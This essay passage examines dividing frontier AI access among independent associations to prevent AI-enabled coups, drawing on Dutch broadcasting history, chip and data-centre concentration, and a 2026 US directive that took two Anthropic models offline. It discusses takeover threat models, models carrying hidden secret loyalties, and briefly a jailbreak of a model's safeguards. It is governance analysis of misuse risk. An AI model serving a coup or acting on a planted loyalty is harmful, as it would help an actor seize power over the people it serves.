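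To reduce these dangers, it proposes that AI companies make rules against using their models for a coup, check the models for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several independent parties. It also proposes that governments oversee the companies more closely, with technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Governments should also avoid merging AI development into a single national project unless other risks make that necessary.

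Sharing access mainly helps against the third danger. Four associations with good chatbots could do little to stop a president with an army of loyal machines. The first danger depends more on how far armies and ministries replace people with machines, and on whose orders the machines follow. An army still made up mostly of humans keeps much of the old protection, whoever owns the best AI.

### The argument in premises

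The case for dividing access can be set out in three premises:

1. To seize control with AI, an actor needs command of enough capability to overcome those who would resist.
2. If rivals hold substantial shares, no actor has that much, because the rivals can notice an attempt, refuse to help and use their own systems against it.
3. The division survives pressure from whoever supplies the infrastructure that the holders share.

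If all three are true, dividing access should keep any one actor from taking control.

The first premise seems right, but "enough" depends on what everyone else has. If AI speeds up AI research, a group with a slight lead might pull far ahead before its rivals react. So rivals need access to the newest systems, because last year's may not be good enough.

The second premise holds only if similar AI gives rivals similar power, which is doubtful. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) distinguishes economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power. An association allied with the police has more physical power than one with the same number of chips but no such ally. Dividing computing power doesn't remove that difference, so it can only supplement the usual division of power between courts, parliament, police and army.

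The third premise was the weak point in Dutch radio. The broadcasters shared Nozema's transmitters, and the German occupiers were able to dissolve all the broadcasters in 1941. AI has several layers of shared infrastructure, and how much power a supplier has depends on the layer.

### Chips and data centres

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan has for years made about 90% of the most advanced chips, by common estimates, and Nvidia designs most of those used for AI. Any of these companies, or a government with authority over one, could stop a group from buying more chips. But the chips a group already owns keep working for years, which gives it some time to find another source.

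Data centres are less concentrated, but most of their computing power is under the jurisdiction of a few governments. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 large AI computing clusters. In early 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in this dataset and China about 15 per cent. Companies owned 80 per cent of the computing power in the dataset, up from 40 per cent in 2019. The dataset covers an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, so these shares are rough and may have changed since.

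The largest cluster, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and had cost about seven billion dollars, while GPT-NL was trained on 88 chips. No association could pay for a cluster that size out of members' contributions, so groups that wanted to train a frontier model would have to share a data centre or rent one. The owner of a rented data centre can cut off a group's access within minutes. Even if five groups rented from five different American companies, all five companies would answer to the US government.

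### Weights, updates and access rights

Model weights are much easier to divide because they are so easy to copy. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls then work only at the right chokepoints. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has also left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open models.

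The White House also left open models out of its 2026 framework for frontier AI, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The framework relies on developers' cooperation, and a consultant quoted in the article said it "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two advanced open Chinese models.

Published weights are the hardest layer for a supplier to take back. A group that has them still needs chips and electricity to run the model, as well as updates. A two-year-old model might serve a school or a newspaper well, but it would probably be a poor defence against a rival using the newest model to break into the group's computers.

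Access rights are the easiest to divide but also the easiest to lose, because most customers of the leading AI companies don't have the model weights, only a service that the company can end. Five associations could each sign a contract for access within a week, but the companies could cut them all off even faster.

### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, all users lost access to Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had released Fable 5 widely that week. Fable was a limited version of the more advanced Mythos, which Anthropic offered to very few customers because of cybersecurity fears, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

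That Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a government directive, based on export controls, that barred all foreign nationals from using either model inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) attributes the directive to the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to switch both models off for all its customers to be sure of complying. Presumably the company had no quick way to check everyone's nationality.

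The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, which essentially meant asking the model to read some software and fix the flaws. The company said this had turned up only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the government published no evidence against its account at the time.

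Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the jailbreak report apparently came from Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies much of its computing power, and develops models of its own. If so, Amazon helped set off the withdrawal. Transformer called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. Because the government was already on bad terms with Anthropic, outsiders could not easily tell whether the government was worried about safety or wanted to hurt the company.

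The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The models had been restricted for 18 days.

Whatever the government's motive, this is strong evidence against the third premise where groups have only access rights. Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of frontier models. An article at Just Security argued that the administration had no legal basis for a compulsory permit system and that courts would immediately frustrate any attempt to run one. But the Commerce Department used export controls, and by 10:30 on the evening of the directive the Associated Press was reporting that the models were offline. No court could realistically have stepped in before users lost access.

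Competition between companies only partly protected users. Anthropic's older models stayed available, as did those of its competitors. But on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration. One government had restricted the newest models of two rival companies within two weeks.

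If five Dutch associations had held contracts for Fable, they would all have lost it on the same evening, and as foreigners they would have been among those the order was meant to exclude. If each had used a different American company, most would have kept their service in June, but a later order could still have cut them off. An open model running on their own chips in the Netherlands would have kept working.

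Some government power over AI companies is desirable, since *AI-Enabled Coups* warns of coups by company leaders as well as politicians. Anthropic itself has said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

The process that followed was not transparent. The June order directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework that lets officials examine new models for up to thirty days before the public can use them (De Mooy 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but had still not published it by mid-October. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether companies could still share them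 with other governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

A secret framework under the executive does little to spread oversight and could make exclusive access easier to hide, though testing a model for thirty days is very different from using it to take power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wanted the legislature to have enough expertise to check such arrangements, but it can hardly check them without knowing the rules.

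### A right to refuse

In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025), the legal scholars Mei and Broyde apply consociation to AI. Like Lijphart, they take the term from Althusius. They want communities to have a say over AI systems that governments use on them, for example to allocate benefits or housing. Native American tribes, municipalities and tenant councils could accept a system, set conditions or refuse it. American states could likewise decline to run AI programmes designed by the federal government.

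Under Mei and Broyde's proposal, a tenant council could challenge, change and in some cases veto a housing authority's plan to use software to choose tenants or decide whose repairs come first. This would extend an existing role, since American rules already recognise such councils as the sole representatives of tenants in public housing.

The tribal example shows that group autonomy can leave individual members unprotected. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), a woman challenged her tribe's rule, which admitted the children of men who married outside the tribe but not the children of women who did. The Supreme Court left the rule in place. Mei and Broyde conclude that a tribe should also control any AI it uses to decide membership, even if outsiders object. A woman in that position would then have no more protection from the software's decisions than from the rule.

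A right to refuse is also of little use to those who would lose too much by refusing. Mei and Broyde discuss a 2012 ruling on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, which then made up more than a tenth of most state budgets. The Supreme Court held that the federal government could not force states to accept an expansion of Medicaid by threatening to take away all their existing Medicaid money. A group that relied on one AI supplier for its schools, accounts and medical advice would be in a similar position to those states, but the ruling would not protect it from a private company.

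The proposal protects people from systems they do not want governments to use on them. It gives them no share of chips or weights, and a tenant council's veto would not stop a general from acquiring a loyal army. Spreading the power to act would require giving groups their own computing power as well as vetoes.

### Five associations and one data centre

In an invented example, five associations with a million members in total share a data centre with 10,000 chips. Training a strong model takes 400,000 chip-days, or 40 days if it uses all the chips.

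| Association | Members | Chips under equal shares | Days to train | Chips by membership | Days to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 4,000 | 100 |
| B | 250,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 2,500 | 160 |
| C | 200,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 2,000 | 200 |
| D | 100,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 400 |
| E | 50,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 500 | 800 |

Equal shares give each member of E eight times as much computing power as each member of A, and A's members would probably resent this as much as AVRO's members did in 1930. Shares by membership treat people more equally, but A could then train eight models in the time E needed for one, and with technology that improves quickly, E would never catch up.

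The two rules also differ in how easily a few associations could dominate. Suppose seizing power required more than half of the chips. At least three associations would have to cooperate under equal shares, while A would need only B or C under shares by membership. Equal shares are therefore safer here, though less fair to members.

An association could also cheat under each rule, by splitting in two to claim a second share where shares are equal, or by inflating its membership where shares depend on size, as AVRO did when it merged with a television magazine.

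Neither rule stops an association from using its own chips for something dangerous, such as training a model to attack power grids. The associations could therefore require joint approval for certain uses, while leaving each free to do ordinary work with its share. They would have to decide how many associations must approve such a use.

The table assumes that each association has a one in ten chance of joining a plot to misuse the data centre and a one in ten chance of rejecting a sound proposal. It also assumes that they decide independently.

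| Approvals needed | Associations needed to block | Chance that enough join a plot | Chance that a sound proposal fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 41% |

Each extra approval required makes misuse much less likely but also makes deadlock much more likely. Requiring four approvals out of five looks like a reasonable compromise on these numbers, but different assumptions could easily favour another rule.

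Someone also has to enforce the vote. If the data centre's operator does it, the associations must trust the operator. They could instead encrypt the weights of their most dangerous model and divide the key, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Any four parts of the key would unlock the weights, while three would reveal nothing. This protects the model only until four associations unlock it. After that, they still have to make sure that nobody copies it or uses it for something else.

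None of these rules would help if the government seized the data centre or the power company cut off its electricity. The associations would be safer with two smaller data centres in different countries, run by different companies, although this would cost more and slow down large training runs.

### Theft and misuse

More copies of a dangerous model give thieves more places to steal it from. If five associations each kept a copy and each had a 2 per cent chance a year of losing it, the chance that at least one copy leaked would be almost 10 per cent a year. The thief might do more harm with the model than any of the associations would.

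The associations could keep one well-guarded copy of a model's weights and give everyone access to it. That would reduce the risk of theft or leaks, but it would bring back the problem of June 2026, because whoever controlled the copy could shut everyone out. Groups that hold the weights themselves are harder to cut off. For models that could help someone kill thousands of people, one or two guarded copies under joint control seem better than five separate ones. For most other models, the risk of theft is probably low enough to let each association have its own copy.

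### Deadlock

Shared control can also leave nobody in control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, a group that cannot agree on its goals has lost control even if no person or machine has taken it. Five associations that argued for a week about how to answer a cyberattack might be in this position.

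The associations could reduce the danger by agreeing in advance on defensive measures that need no vote. They could also make stopping a project easier than starting one, for example by letting any two associations pause a project for a few days. But an association secretly helping an attacker could use the pause to keep the others from responding.

### Collusion

The small probabilities in the second table depend on the associations deciding independently. Real leaders talk to each other, and Dutch broadcasters secured a joint monopoly on programme listings even though they competed for members. Five leaders who agreed to share power among themselves could approve anything, and dividing the data centre would only have determined whose agreement was needed.

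The worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* also applies inside each association. If AI does the work of the staff, a director no longer needs their cooperation and can make a secret deal that employees would once have refused to carry out. Public votes, limited terms for directors and outside inspectors with access to the data centre's records would make this harder. Members would also need real power over their leaders, which the KRO's supporters, for example, lacked.

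A secret loyalty built into a model could have the same effect without any agreement between the leaders. If all five associations adapted the same model and its developer had hidden such a loyalty in it, the developer could command all five systems. Using models from several developers would be safer, though checking them all would be more expensive.

### Choosing the groups

Somebody has to decide which groups get a share. Mei and Broyde ask what should give some institutions standing when others, such as unions, school boards and churches, might not have it, but they leave the question open. American law already recognises tribes and tenant councils, but it has no list of groups entitled to computing power, and a government that drew one up could favour its allies.

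In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) suggest a way to make this less arbitrary. They look for points in AI development where the people affected could decide together, such as whether to build a system and which training data and objectives to use. Different groups may deserve more weight at different points, so the researchers want people to set the weights democratically too, for instance through a council that deliberates with expert advice.

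Such a council would be better than a minister deciding alone, but somebody must also choose the council. Drawing its members by lot from the whole population would at least keep existing organisations from filling it with their own people. Bachmann and colleagues mainly consider joint decisions about an AI system. If all the groups voted on one system run by a single company, they might influence its behaviour a great deal, but the company or its government could still switch it off.

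The choice of groups can also become outdated. Mei and Broyde cite the political scientist Daniel Elazar's observation that consociational systems tend to erode when leaders lose their authority to represent their communities. An association could keep its 2,000 chips long after most of its members stopped caring how it used them. Reviewing the shares every few years would help if the associations already holding chips did not control the review.
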